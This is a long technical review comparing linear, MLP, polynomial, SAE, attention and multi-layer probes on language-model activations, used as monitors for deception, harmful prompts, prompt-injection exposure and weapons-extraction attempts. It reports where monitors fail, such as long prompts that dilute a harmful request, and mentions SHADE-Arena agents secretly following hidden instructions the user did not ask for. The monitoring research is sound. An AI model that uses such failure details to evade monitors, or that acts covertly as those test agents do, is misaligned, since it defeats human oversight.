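| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained) | 1,859 | 1,845 | 2,144 |
| RealMLP (MLPs, tuned and combined) | 1,476 | 1,464 | 1,670 |
| LightGBM (decision trees, tuned and combined) | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| Random forest (default settings) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Linear models (tuned and combined) | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

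The three linear entries rank 94th, 95th and 98th. Pretrained models fill the top places without tuning, and RealMLP, the best conventional neural network, ranks 21st.

Most probes classify, so the regression column, where linear models do worst, matters less here. On the classification tables, two simple MLPs with default settings are rated 1,087 and 1,043, about the same as carefully tuned linear models at 1,070. After tuning and combining, the same MLPs reach 1,298 and 1,252, so most of their potential advantage over linear models depends on these steps.

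Elo ratings count wins but ignore their size. Cheng and colleagues also report how much of a method's error would disappear if it matched the best method on every table, which is 32% for the tuned linear models on classification. A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 would reach about 0.93 if its error fell by that much. That gap is close to the largest that Knauer and Rodner counted as similar performance, so the two benchmarks disagree less than they appear to.

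TabArena's smallest tables are the size of Knauer and Rodner's largest, which leaves open whether pretrained models also lead on smaller ones. Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IID*, tested 11 models on 142 tables, some with little more than 100 training rows. The pretrained models did best on tables with up to 10,000 training rows, including the smallest group, which had 100 to 1,000. Van Leeuwen and van Erp (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, drew samples of fewer than 500 rows from TabArena's tables. On these samples, pretrained models outperformed traditional regression and tree-based methods at predicting both classes and numbers.

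Several people who run these benchmarks also develop pretrained tabular models, so an outside comparison is useful. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 classification methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. The newest pretrained models had the best average results, and their lead was largest when samples were small or defaults were rare. Safety data can be even more imbalanced, for example when a team has three confirmed cases of deception and thousands of ordinary answers.

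### How a pretrained tabular model predicts

TabPFN does not fit any weights to a new table. It is a transformer that takes the labelled rows and an unlabelled row as input, and outputs a probability for each possible label. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, explain this as approximate Bayesian inference. Write D for the labelled rows, x for the new row and π for one possible relation between the columns and the label. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every π, and updates it to p(π | D) after seeing the labelled rows. The prediction is then the average over all the relations that remain plausible:

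p(y | x, D) = ∫ π(y | x) p(π | D) dπ

Calculating this average for each new dataset is usually slow, so TabPFN's developers trained a transformer to output it directly. For the version that Zhang and colleagues describe, they generated about 130 million synthetic tables. Each table came from a random causal graph, in which every variable depends on its parents through a randomly drawn neural network or decision tree, plus noise. The developers hid the labels of some rows and trained the transformer to predict them from the other rows, with a loss of −log p for the correct label. The output that minimises this loss on average is the Bayesian prediction above, with the distribution of synthetic tables as its prior.

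Zhang and colleagues tested how well this prior works when the true relation is linear. They generated tables with 100 columns, of which 1 to 30 affected the outcome, and compared TabPFN with LASSO, a linear regression whose penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. LASSO should suit this task well, and they gave it another 1,000 rows for choosing its penalty. Even so, TabPFN tended to predict better when 10 or fewer columns affected the outcome.

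The bias-variance decomposition shows why. With 500 rows and slightly more signal than noise, the estimated coefficients of the relevant columns had these errors:

| Relevant columns | Method | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | TabPFN | 0.0004 | 0.0081 | 0.0085 |
| 5 | LASSO | 0.0172 | 0.0085 | 0.0257 |
| 30 | TabPFN | 0.0387 | 0.0783 | 0.1170 |
| 30 | LASSO | 0.0301 | 0.0579 | 0.0880 |

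With 5 relevant columns, the two methods have nearly equal variance, but LASSO does worse than TabPFN because its penalty shrinks the real coefficients along with the spurious ones. With 30 relevant columns, TabPFN has both higher bias and higher variance, possibly because linear relations spread over many columns are rare in the synthetic tables it was trained on. Its prior would then favour other kinds of relations, and 500 rows would be too few to correct it.

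### Linearity as one kind of prior

Regularised logistic regression has a prior too. With λ = 1/(2τ²), L2-regularised logistic regression finds the most probable weights given the labels, if each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance τ². Under this prior, the relation is certainly linear and the weights are probably small. If that is roughly true, the method needs few labels because it has little left to learn, but no value of λ can correct for a relation that is far from linear.

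A prior can favour linear relations without ruling out the rest. In the earlier mismatch example, where a reply is a lie if the answer differs from the one the model has stored as correct, imagine a learner that considers only two rules. One is the mismatch rule and the other is a linear rule that agrees with it on three of the four combinations of answer and stored belief. The learner starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the linear rule. Suppose that the mismatch rule is true, all four combinations are equally common, and 90% of labels follow the rule. On the one combination where the rules disagree, a correct label multiplies the odds for the mismatch rule by 9 and an incorrect one divides them by 9. The expected change in the log odds per label is therefore

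¼ × (0.9 − 0.1) × log 9 = 0.2 log 9

On average, ten labels are enough to move the odds on the mismatch rule from 9 to 1 against to 9 to 1 in favour. An MLP that starts from random weights would need many more, because a huge number of other functions are about as likely under that starting point, and the labels have to exclude them.

So with small samples, a good prior matters more than the size of the network, and linearity with small weights is one such prior. The TabPFN that Zhang and colleagues tested has about 7 million parameters, far more than any MLP probe a team would train on 300 labels, but it learned them almost entirely from synthetic tables. In their own experiments on synthetic data, van Leeuwen and van Erp gave parametric models of the correct form increasingly informative priors to see how much prior knowledge those models needed to match pretrained ones. The pretrained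 models were competitive even when the priors were strong and accurate.

Cheng and colleagues separated the effect of the prior from that of the architecture. They first improved the synthetic tables for TabICLv2, an existing pretrained model, without changing its architecture. This raised its rating on TabArena's regression tables by 228 points, and changes to the architecture then added another 108. On classification, better synthetic tables added only 12 points and the architecture 64. The original model already had a strong prior, so the small gain doesn't show that priors are unimportant for classification, but it does suggest that refining the prior further doesn't guarantee a better classifier.

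Linear models also have uneven results, as expected of a method that assumes one kind of relation. Cheng and colleagues rank 41 methods on the 98 classification tables from Purucker and colleagues' benchmark. Tuned linear models have a slightly worse average rank than tuned random forests, 29.4 against 28.9, but a better harmonic mean rank, 16.6 against 22.0, which depends mostly on a method's best results. The linear prior hurts performance on most tables and is close to ideal on a few. How well a linear probe works therefore depends on which kind of table activations resemble.

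### How far activations resemble these tables

The most obvious difference between the benchmark tables and model activations is the number of columns. Only one of the 44 tables in Knauer and colleagues' benchmark has more than 100. They left out another small table partly because it had about 60 times as many columns as the widest one they kept. A table of activations with 4,096 coordinates each would also have been an outlier.

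The benchmark by Purucker and colleagues includes a few closer matches, such as a table of 187 tissue samples with 22,215 gene measurements each, and a prostate cancer detection table with 322 samples and 15,154 columns. After controlling for other properties of the tables, they found that high dimensionality had no significant effect on how well the best pretrained model ranked. But they counted any table with more than 100 columns as high-dimensional, so the result provides little evidence about tables with thousands.

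The meaning of the columns matters more. A medical table might contain age, blood pressure and sex, and it makes sense to treat each separately. Pretrained tabular models are designed to do this. The latest TabPFN ranks every value against the others in its column, according to Prior Labs' technical report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). Ranking suits blood pressure better than the coordinates of an activation, because rotating the whole activation space would change every coordinate without losing any information.

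Such a rotation does not change the predictions of L2-regularised logistic regression. If R is the rotation and w the original weights, Rw gives every rotated activation the same score that w gave the original, and the penalty is the same because Rw is as long as w. The method therefore requires only that some direction carries the signal, whether or not that direction lines up with individual coordinates. A direction in activation space normally has non-zero weights on nearly all the coordinates, and TabPFN handled this kind of relation worst in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

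Linearity should also be a better prior for activations than for medical tables. A language model's layers read the residual stream through linear projections, and training has shaped the activations so that later layers can use them. No such process has shaped blood pressure and age so that a weighted sum would predict a disease. Wherever the linear representation hypothesis holds, earlier layers have already done the nonlinear computation. Linear probes would therefore probably do better than the low ranks of linear models on ordinary tables suggest.

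The tabular benchmarks contain some data that resembles activations. In MulTaBench, a set of 40 tables with text or image columns, most methods receive the text as a vector from a frozen language model, reduced to 30 principal components. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 outperformed all previously published methods on MulTaBench. Purucker and colleagues turn each text into a 4,096-number vector with the language model Qwen3-Embedding-8B and keep the first 32 numbers. For texts averaging over 50 characters, simple word-frequency features usually gave better predictions, perhaps because 32 numbers are too few. These results show that pretrained tabular models can use language-model vectors, but not that they use them better than a linear probe would, because the tables also have other columns and the vectors are heavily compressed.

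A team can easily test on its own data whether a nonlinear readout beats a linear probe. The first TabPFN accepted at most 100 columns, but version 3.5 accepts 6,000, so a whole activation of 4,096 coordinates now fits. It needs no tuning, so no labels are used up on choosing settings. The team can run both TabPFN and a regularised linear probe on the same 50 principal components, and again on the full activations. If TabPFN does no better than the linear probe on held-out examples, an MLP trained from scratch on the same labels is unlikely to help. If it does clearly better, the activations probably contain nonlinear structure that the linear probe misses.

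The held-out examples have to come from different scenarios than the training examples. Purucker and colleagues call a split grouped if it keeps all rows from one source, such as a hospital, on the same side. Ten paraphrases of one deceptive scenario form such a group. On two grouped tables, they found that a random split drastically changed the ranking of methods. Pretrained models were also weaker on grouped tables, where tuned conventional methods beat them. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 has caught up on tables with up to 100,000 rows.

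Even if TabPFN performs best on this test, it would be awkward to use as a monitor. It has 220 million parameters and compares each new row with stored information about the training rows, whereas a linear probe needs 4,096 multiplications per activation. The extra computation is acceptable in an audit of a few thousand answers, but hard to justify on every token of live traffic. TabPFN's prior also comes from synthetic tables unrelated to language models. A readout pretrained on activations from many labelled tasks could have a prior that fits activations much better.

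## Fitting linear and neural probes to the same activations

Linear and neural readouts are easiest to compare when both receive the same activations and labels. Several groups have done this with language models, and their results disagree. One reason is that researchers usually also tune, regularise or average the two readouts differently, so one may do better because of how it was trained rather than because it is linear or nonlinear.

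### Five kinds of probe on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". They took the last token's activation (3,584 coordinates) from Gemma-2-9B for each text and fitted five kinds of probe to these activations. The two linear probes were logistic regression with an L2 penalty and unpenalized logistic regression on at most 100 principal components. The other three were nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of the most similar training examples), XGBoost (which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees) and an MLP with one to three hidden layers of 16 to 64 units.

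With 1,024 training examples, or fewer if the dataset was smaller, L2-regularised logistic regression had the highest test AUROC more often than any other method. Each method was tuned over ten settings. For logistic regression, these were penalties spanning ten orders of magnitude, which covers nearly every sensible choice. For the MLP, the ten were drawn at random from 225 combinations of depth, width, learning rate and weight decay. A more thorough search might have made the MLP the best method on more tasks, but a team with few labels could not rely on such a search.

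The choice of tasks also limits what a neural probe could gain. About a fifth of the 113 tasks involve detecting a two-word phrase, and for "living room" logistic regression already has an AUROC of 1.000. In three news-topic tasks, a single feature that tracks text length gives an AUROC of about 0.99. Neural probes have much more room to improve on other tasks, such as judging common-sense statements, where logistic regression reached only 0.695. A count of wins over all the tasks mixes those with room for improvement and those with almost none.

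For smaller samples, Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether a sixth kind of probe would improve on the other five. At each of 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024, they picked the method with the best validation AUROC and tested only that one. This imitates how a builder would choose a probe, but it doesn't rank the five methods at each size, so it can't show whether the MLP falls further behind at 50 labels. At the smallest sizes, most methods had a perfect validation score, so the choice depended on a tie-breaking rule.

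### Features learned without labels

The sixth kind of probe used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained on unlabelled activations to rewrite each one as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Its encoder computes

z = σ(Wx + c)

where σ sets small values to zero. Each coordinate of z, called a latent, measures how strongly one dictionary direction is present. The encoder has the same form as the first layer of an MLP probe, but its training used no task labels. A linear probe on z is therefore a nonlinear readout of x with only a few weights left to fit. It is also a simple version of the readout pretrained on activations that might suit small samples better than TabPFN.

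Kantamneni and colleagues used dictionaries of 16,000 to a million latents. They fitted logistic regression to the 16 or 128 latents in each dictionary whose average values differed most between the two classes. If single latents matched the concepts in the tasks, this should have helped most when labels were scarce.

Adding SAE probes to the candidates gave no consistent gain at any sample size. With the full training sets, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and choosing it in those cases slightly lowered average test performance. The extra probes also didn't help when positives made up between 5% and 95% of the examples, or when up to half of the training labels were wrong, though the wrong-label test compared only logistic regression and one SAE probe. Results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar overall.

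One likely reason is that the concepts were spread over many latents. On almost every task, performance kept rising as the probe received more latents, so keeping only 16 discarded part of the signal and added statistical bias. Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that even a perfect dictionary of the model's features might give only a mild advantage. If a concept lies along one direction, logistic regression can find that direction without a dictionary.

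Fitting very few parameters did help in one way when labels were wrong. In CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a classifier using a single latent agreed with the vote far more often than logistic regression did, apparently because it had too little capacity to learn the annotators' mistakes. But its overall accuracy against the vote was about the same as logistic regression's, so it must have done worse on the sentences where the label and the vote agreed.

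The study also shows that a weak baseline can make a method look better than it is. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes that took the maximum of each latent over all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, SAE probes beat last-token logistic regression on 19.6% of datasets, compared with 2.2% when both read only the last token. The figure fell from 19.6% to 8.7% once the baselines included an attention probe, which also reads every token, so more than half of the apparent advantage came from comparing the SAE probes with a baseline that read only the last token.

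### Adding interactions to a linear probe

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, come closer to isolating nonlinearity. They start from a fitted linear probe and add terms of increasing degree:

s = b + w·x + Σₖ Σᵣ gₖᵣ (hₖᵣ·x)ᵏ

where k runs from 2 up to the chosen degree and r from 1 to 64. Each hₖᵣ is a trained direction and each gₖᵣ a trained coefficient. Squaring the weighted sum hₖᵣ·x multiplies every pair of coordinates together, so the quadratic terms can depend on combinations of coordinates. For Gemma 3 27B, whose activations have 5,376 coordinates, a separate weight for every ordered pair would take about 29 million numbers. The 64 directions and their coefficients take 344,128.

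A single quadratic term can separate matches from mismatches in the earlier example. If h computes u − v, the difference between the given and the stored answer, then h² is 4 for every mismatch and 0 for every match. Quadratic terms can also distinguish two classes that have the same mean when one has a larger spread.

Oldfield and colleagues fit logistic regression, freeze its weights, train the quadratic terms to improve its predictions, freeze those, and continue up to degree 5. Without the added terms, the probe is exactly the original linear one, so any difference in performance comes from those terms. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because they tuned the added terms over 27 combinations of training settings and the linear probe over six penalties.

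The task was to detect harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a dataset with many adversarially written examples. It was split into about 69,000 prompts for training and 17,000 for validation, with a separate test set of 1,725. Each probe's input was the average activation over the prompt's tokens. On Gemma, the full polynomial and the MLP probe each have about 1.38 million weights. That is about 20 weights per training label, the same ratio as for a linear probe on 4,096 coordinates with 200 labels. The scores below are F1 in percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that are flagged).

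| Model | Linear, validation / test | MLP, validation / test | Polynomial, validation / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.83 / 88.03 | 98.31 / 88.49 | 98.34 / 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.77 / 85.53 | 97.57 / 85.48 | 97.62 / 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 / 86.70 | 98.21 / 87.86 | 98.13 / 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.10 / 83.24 | 97.12 / 83.77 | 97.18 / 84.48 |

Nonlinearity clearly helps on the validation prompts, which are a random sample of the training data. On Qwen3, the polynomial probe closes 44% of the gap between the linear probe's score and a perfect score on these prompts, but almost none of the gap on the test prompts. Every probe scores 9 to 13 points lower on test than on validation, far more than the difference between any two probes. Much of what the polynomial's extra terms learned seems to be specific to the training data.

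Gains on particular kinds of harm may be larger than the average. On Gemma, the polynomial was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts involving social stereotypes. On ToxicChat, which it had not trained on, it flagged 8.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 12.5% for the linear probe, and caught slightly more of the toxic ones.

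Some of the polynomial's gain disappears when the linear probe is fitted to a better layer. At layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B, the polynomial raised the test score from 83.18 to 84.48. But a linear probe at layer 12 scored 84.62, and the polynomial added only 0.16 there. Oldfield and colleagues tested six layers in each of three Llama models. When each probe uses the layer where it scored best on validation data, the polynomial's advantage on that data is 3.0, 1.7 and 1.2 points for the models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. On the test set, the advantage is only 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 points, and there are too few test prompts for differences that small to mean much.

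The polynomial does have a practical advantage for monitoring, because a monitor can stop after the linear term when the prediction is already confident and compute the higher-order terms only for doubtful prompts. This performed almost as well as the full polynomial while using only slightly more weights per prompt than the linear probe. Oldfield and colleagues did not test the polynomial on small datasets, where they expect that both it and the MLP would need stronger regularisation.

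### An MLP that won in all 84 settings

The clearest win for a neural readout comes from *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026). Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solved maths problems from GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (harder, competition-style problems), then judged their own solutions. A probe read the model's activations just before the verdict and predicted whether the solution was correct.

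Its input was the output of individual attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that move information separately. Gulati and Wunder ranked the heads by how well a linear discriminant on each head alone separated correct from incorrect solutions in the training data, and kept the top 32, which gave 4,096 to 8,192 coordinates. Each probe trained on about 7,000 labelled solutions, of which roughly 370 to 2,140 were wrong, depending on the model and dataset.

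They then varied the number of heads, the penalty on the logistic regression and the size of the MLP, one at a time. The MLP had the higher AUROC in all 84 settings. When they compared each method's best result from the whole grid, the MLP still led by 0.054 to 0.156, a large gap for probes on the same activations. The selection of heads can't explain this gap, because the heads were chosen with a linear criterion, which should favour the linear probe if it favours either.

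The 84 settings are 14 variations on each of six combinations of model and dataset. Each combination uses the same test solutions throughout, so the evidence is closer to six wins than to 84. The wins are large, but Gulati and Wunder caution that the two methods differed in ensembling, class balancing, optimisation and regularisation as well as in their hidden layer, and that the result doesn't show nonlinearity to be the cause.

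Ensembling probably explains little of the gap. The MLP's score was an average over five networks with different random starting weights, whose individual AUROCs had a standard deviation of only 0.003 to 0.014. Regularisation is a more serious concern. The MLP stopped training when its held-out performance stopped improving, which limits how much noise it can fit. The logistic regression relied on its penalty, and the strongest one tried was 5,000 times weaker than the strongest in Kantamneni and colleagues' grid. That may have been too weak for data with about as many coordinates as labels.

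Logistic regression also kept improving as it received more heads, while the MLP stayed about the same, so a linear probe that read more heads could recover part of what the MLP extracted from 32. The experiment changed one setting at a time, so it never combined many heads with a strong penalty, and that combination may well make the best linear probe. The results are good evidence that this MLP beat this logistic regression, but weaker evidence that the information was stored nonlinearly.

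These 84 comparisons also use AUROC, which may not predict which probe is more useful in practice. Suppose a team can review only a fraction m of all answers and picks those with the lowest scores. Write R(m) for the share of wrong answers it catches and π for the share of all answers that are wrong. Gulati and Wunder show that

∫₀¹ R(m) dm = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC

so AUROC gives a budget of 80% the same importance as one of 5%. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the MLP probe's AUROC was 0.858 and that of the model's own stated judgement was 0.873. Yet with a 5% budget, the probe caught 40% of the wrong answers and the model's judgement 31%. A linear and a neural probe with similar AUROCs could differ just as much.

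### What separates the wins from the losses

The number of labels explains part of the pattern. Hai and Li's MLP mostly did worse than a linear probe with 300 examples. Logistic regression was most often the best of five methods with about 1,000 examples, and the nonlinear probes that did better than linear ones had about 7,000 and 69,000 examples. None of these studies gives a reason to expect an MLP trained from scratch to beat a linear probe with a few hundred labels.

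Even with many labels, however, a neural probe is not always worthwhile. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether the latest material an AI agent has read, such as an email or web page, contains instructions hidden by an attacker. For Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, they had 32,148 labelled points. They tested the probes on environments and attacks that were absent from the training data.

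Linear probes on a single layer reached AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 across eight models, with no search over training settings. These figures are slightly optimistic because Dong and colleagues chose the best layer on the same test data. They also did 24 runs with various probe architectures and choices of layers, which reached AUROCs of 0.810 to 0.972, and concluded that the simple linear probe was strong and reliable. Those runs changed the layers as well as the architecture, so the range doesn't isolate the effect of nonlinearity. But when a linear probe already scores above 0.93, a neural one has little room to improve on it. Training on only 256 examples still gave an AUROC of 0.909.

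How much a neural probe can improve on a linear one may depend on what the label describes. A label for injected instructions in a web page describes text the model has just read, while a label for correctness depends on how a solution compares with the right answer, as in the mismatch example. The attention heads that Gulati and Wunder used may come before the model has computed that comparison, so their MLP might be computing something that later layers compute anyway. They did not test this explanation, but it would fit the Llama 3.2 3B result, where a linear probe at a better layer did as well as a polynomial probe at a worse one.

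If an MLP beats logistic regression on a team's own data, the team can find out why by training the same network again without the ReLU. The score a·(Wx + c) + b is then a weighted sum of the coordinates of x plus a constant, so the network can only represent linear readouts. Everything else stays the same, including the number of weights, the class balancing, the stopping rule and any averaging over several networks. If this version also beats logistic regression by a similar margin, the gain comes from the training recipe, and a better regularised linear probe should match it. If only the version with the ReLU does better, the activations at that layer probably hold information that a linear probe can't read. The team should still try a linear probe at several other layers before accepting the larger one.

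## Widening the input and adding capacity as data grows

If a linear probe doesn't perform well enough, a team can change its input before making the probe nonlinear. A new pooling rule adds no weights, or one extra vector of them if the probe learns how much each token should count. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 coordinates per layer, reading every layer instead of one takes a linear probe from about 4,000 weights to about 188,000. An MLP with 256 hidden units has over a million weights at a single layer. With few labels, it makes sense to try the smallest change first. The same order is reasonable with many labels, because a hidden layer helps little if the pooling rule then dilutes its output.

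### Pooling on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes on about 3,200 labelled prompts, nearly all of them short. Some of their test prompts were close to a million tokens long, with a harmful request placed before, after or between large amounts of harmless code. The table gives error rates in percent. The weighted error combines nine test sets, and a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts at least ten times as much as a missed attack.

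| Probe and pooling rule | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Linear, moving average then maximum | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 8.63 |
| MLP, attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| MLP, attention in a rolling window then maximum | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.64 |
| MLP, attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.38 |

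Both linear probes were trained with mean pooling and differ only in how they score a new prompt. The second takes a moving average over neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest value. This change cut the share of missed long attacks from 99.1% to 1.7%, so the individual token scores already contained evidence of these attacks.

Averaging token scores over a long prompt can hide a short harmful request. Suppose each of the request's 100 tokens scores +4 and every other token scores −1. The request alone has a mean score of 4, but a 900,000-token prompt containing it has a mean of −0.9994, almost the same as the −1 of a completely harmless prompt.

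The attention probe has a hidden layer and learns its own token weights, yet it missed 88% of the long attacks. In a 1,000-token prompt, the 100 harmful tokens receive half of the total weight only if each has 9 times the weight of a harmless token, so its attention score q·x must be higher by log 9, or about 2.2. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the gap must be about 9.1. Training on short prompts doesn't push the probe to learn a gap that large.

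Taking a maximum avoids the dilution but makes false alarms more likely. If the token scores of harmless text were independent and Gaussian, the highest of 500 would typically be about 3 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 900,000 nearly 5. A threshold set on short prompts is then too low for long ones. The moving-average probe flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so its weighted error is worse than the mean-pooled probe's.

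Averaging over more tokens before taking the maximum lowers these chance peaks. The moving average gives each new token half the weight, so it reduces independent noise only as much as averaging three tokens would. The probe in the fourth row takes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and has far fewer false alarms. A variant that takes the maximum over single tokens reached a weighted error of 2.50%, but its results were less certain.

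Pooling therefore explains nearly all the missed long attacks, but it is unclear how much of the remaining improvement comes from the hidden layer, because the windowed probe differs from the moving-average probe in its MLP, learned token weights and window length. A linear probe with a ten-token window would help separate these effects, but Kramár and colleagues did not include one.

The linear probes trained by Kramár and colleagues may also have been poorly trained. On a separate set of public tasks, a linear probe from the same training code had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for the logistic regression that Kantamneni and colleagues had fitted. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to learning rates and regularisation that they had tuned for probes with at least ten times as many weights. Their attention probe reached 0.975 on these tasks, which is 0.161 above their own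 linear probe but only 0.031 above the logistic regression.

Training on long prompts also solved the problem but took 22 times the resources. With 4,096 two-byte coordinates per token, the activations for a million tokens take up about 8 gigabytes, so the full training set does not fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe. The windowed probe, trained almost entirely on short prompts, came within 0.3 percentage points of the weighted error achieved by training on long prompts.

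An automated search also produced a design that uses maxima. Kramár and colleagues started from the attention probe and tested about 2,500 designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The final design had a weighted error of 2.53%. However, the search had some long prompts to optimise against, which the other probes trained on short prompts did not.

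### Variation between training runs

A probe's results also depend on its random starting weights. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 random seeds and kept the run with the lowest validation loss. This lowered the weighted test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with the median run, although the median improvement across designs was only 0.3 points. Replacing the mean-pooled linear probe with the best design lowered the error much more, from 6.4% to under 3% for median runs.

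The mean-pooled linear probe had a median error of 6.4% over 100 runs, and its best run had 6.1%. The logistic loss of a linear probe has no separate local minima, so different starting points should lead to similar solutions. The attention probe varied more, with a median error of 3.8% and a best run of 1.8%. Linear probes can also vary widely between runs. When the moving average and maximum determined the score, they had a median error of 8.4% and a best run of 4.7%, probably because a few extreme tokens determine each result.

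Validation often failed to find the best run. For the attention probe, it selected a run with an error of 3.5%, nearly twice that of the best. The validation data contained no long prompts, so it could not show which runs handled them well. A team with 300 labels is worse off because it has few examples to spare for choosing among runs. Averaging the scores of several runs is safer and uses no labels.

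### Matching the pooling rule to the evidence

The maximum works well when a few tokens carry the evidence, but many labels depend on the whole text. McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules for detecting high-stakes conversations, all on activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. Five of the six use a single weight vector w and differ only in how they combine the token scores sⱼ = w·xⱼ. One of them, which they call the softmax probe, computes

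s = Σⱼ αⱼ sⱼ, with αⱼ = exp(sⱼ/φ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/φ)

The rule approaches the maximum as φ nears zero and the mean as φ becomes very large, because all tokens then have nearly equal weight. McKenzie and colleagues set φ to 5. The softmax probe can emphasise the tokens that look most high-stakes without learning the extra vector q that an attention probe needs.

The attention, softmax and mean rules did best overall and differed little. Attention came first on the development data, and softmax was slightly ahead on the test data. Taking the maximum, either over single tokens or over 40-token averages, nearly matched them on medical dialogues, where particular words may be enough to show the stakes. The mean had failed on the Gemini task. A builder can often predict which case applies by asking whether a person could assign the label after reading only the most suspicious sentence.

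McKenzie and colleagues compared the sample efficiency of several pooling rules and found that mean pooling was strongest with small training sets. The attention and softmax probes overtook it only once they had enough data. The number of weights can't fully explain this, because the softmax probe has no more weights than the mean probe. A likely reason is that the mean averages noise over every token, while a rule that concentrates on a few tokens is more affected by errors in the estimated w. With 300 labels and evidence spread across the text, the mean is a good default.

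A few labels from the target data can improve a probe more than changing its pooling rule. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic conversations, then on labelled examples from the data they would be tested on. As few as 32 of these examples clearly helped, and with more the probes outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Even with 256 target examples, starting from synthetic data worked better than using the target examples alone.

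### Reading several layers

If better pooling isn't enough, a linear probe can read more layers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 recorded attempts to extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They joined the activations from all layers into one vector and fitted a linear probe to it. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations. At that threshold, about 1.4% of the attempts produced a harmful answer that the probe did not flag. Probes that read fewer layers always did worse.

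This probe has to score a reply while the model is still writing it, but each training label describes a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges have the same harmless opening and only one later becomes harmful. A loss that counts every token equally pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens to get z̄ₜ at each position t, and weight the usual logistic loss by those averages:

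loss = Σₜ wₜ × loss(y, z̄ₜ), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ)

Positions that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can classify the opening as harmless in both exchanges. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a high weight and a large penalty. Averaging and weighting each reduced missed attacks, and combining them worked best. Neither adds parameters to the probe, so a team should try these training changes before adding a hidden layer.

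Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of their training data and found that using more did not help. One would expect this once a linear readout has little variance left for more data to remove.

Reading all the layers is riskier when labels are scarce. In the earlier Gaussian example, when estimation noise dominates, multiplying the number of coordinates by 46 is worthwhile only if the squared distance between the classes grows by a factor of more than √46, or about 6.8. This calculation assumes that the noise in each layer is independent. In a real model, the layers overlap heavily because the residual stream is a running total, and this overlap reduces both the noise and the signal that extra layers add. A more cautious option is to fit a separate probe to each of several layers and average their outputs.

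### Four probes trained on up to 153,000 transcripts

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of probe designs on deception, includes this averaged linear probe as its simplest design. Half of its 163,016 transcripts contain a statement that the model should know is false given the rest of the conversation. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues took most of the transcripts from existing datasets and added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply.

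They then tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, where AI agents carry out an ordinary task and, in half the runs, also follow hidden instructions to do something the user did not ask for. After each step, they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user did not ask for. The detection score is the probe's output when they fill in the answer "No" minus its output when they fill in "Yes".

All four probes read the same six layers. Two read only the last token, fitting a separate linear or MLP probe to each layer and averaging the results. The other two, the covariance and axial probes, read every token of the added question and answer and combine the layers from the start. The covariance probe computes the average of 64 learned features and how they vary together across tokens. The axial probe is a small transformer that attends across tokens and across layers in turn.

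| Probe | Tokens read | Weights on Kimi K3 | AUROC on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last | 43,014 | 0.89 |
| MLP | Last | 11,013,126 | 0.94 |
| Covariance | Whole question and answer | 5,538,177 | 0.98 |
| Axial | Whole question and answer | 8,134,401 | 0.98 |

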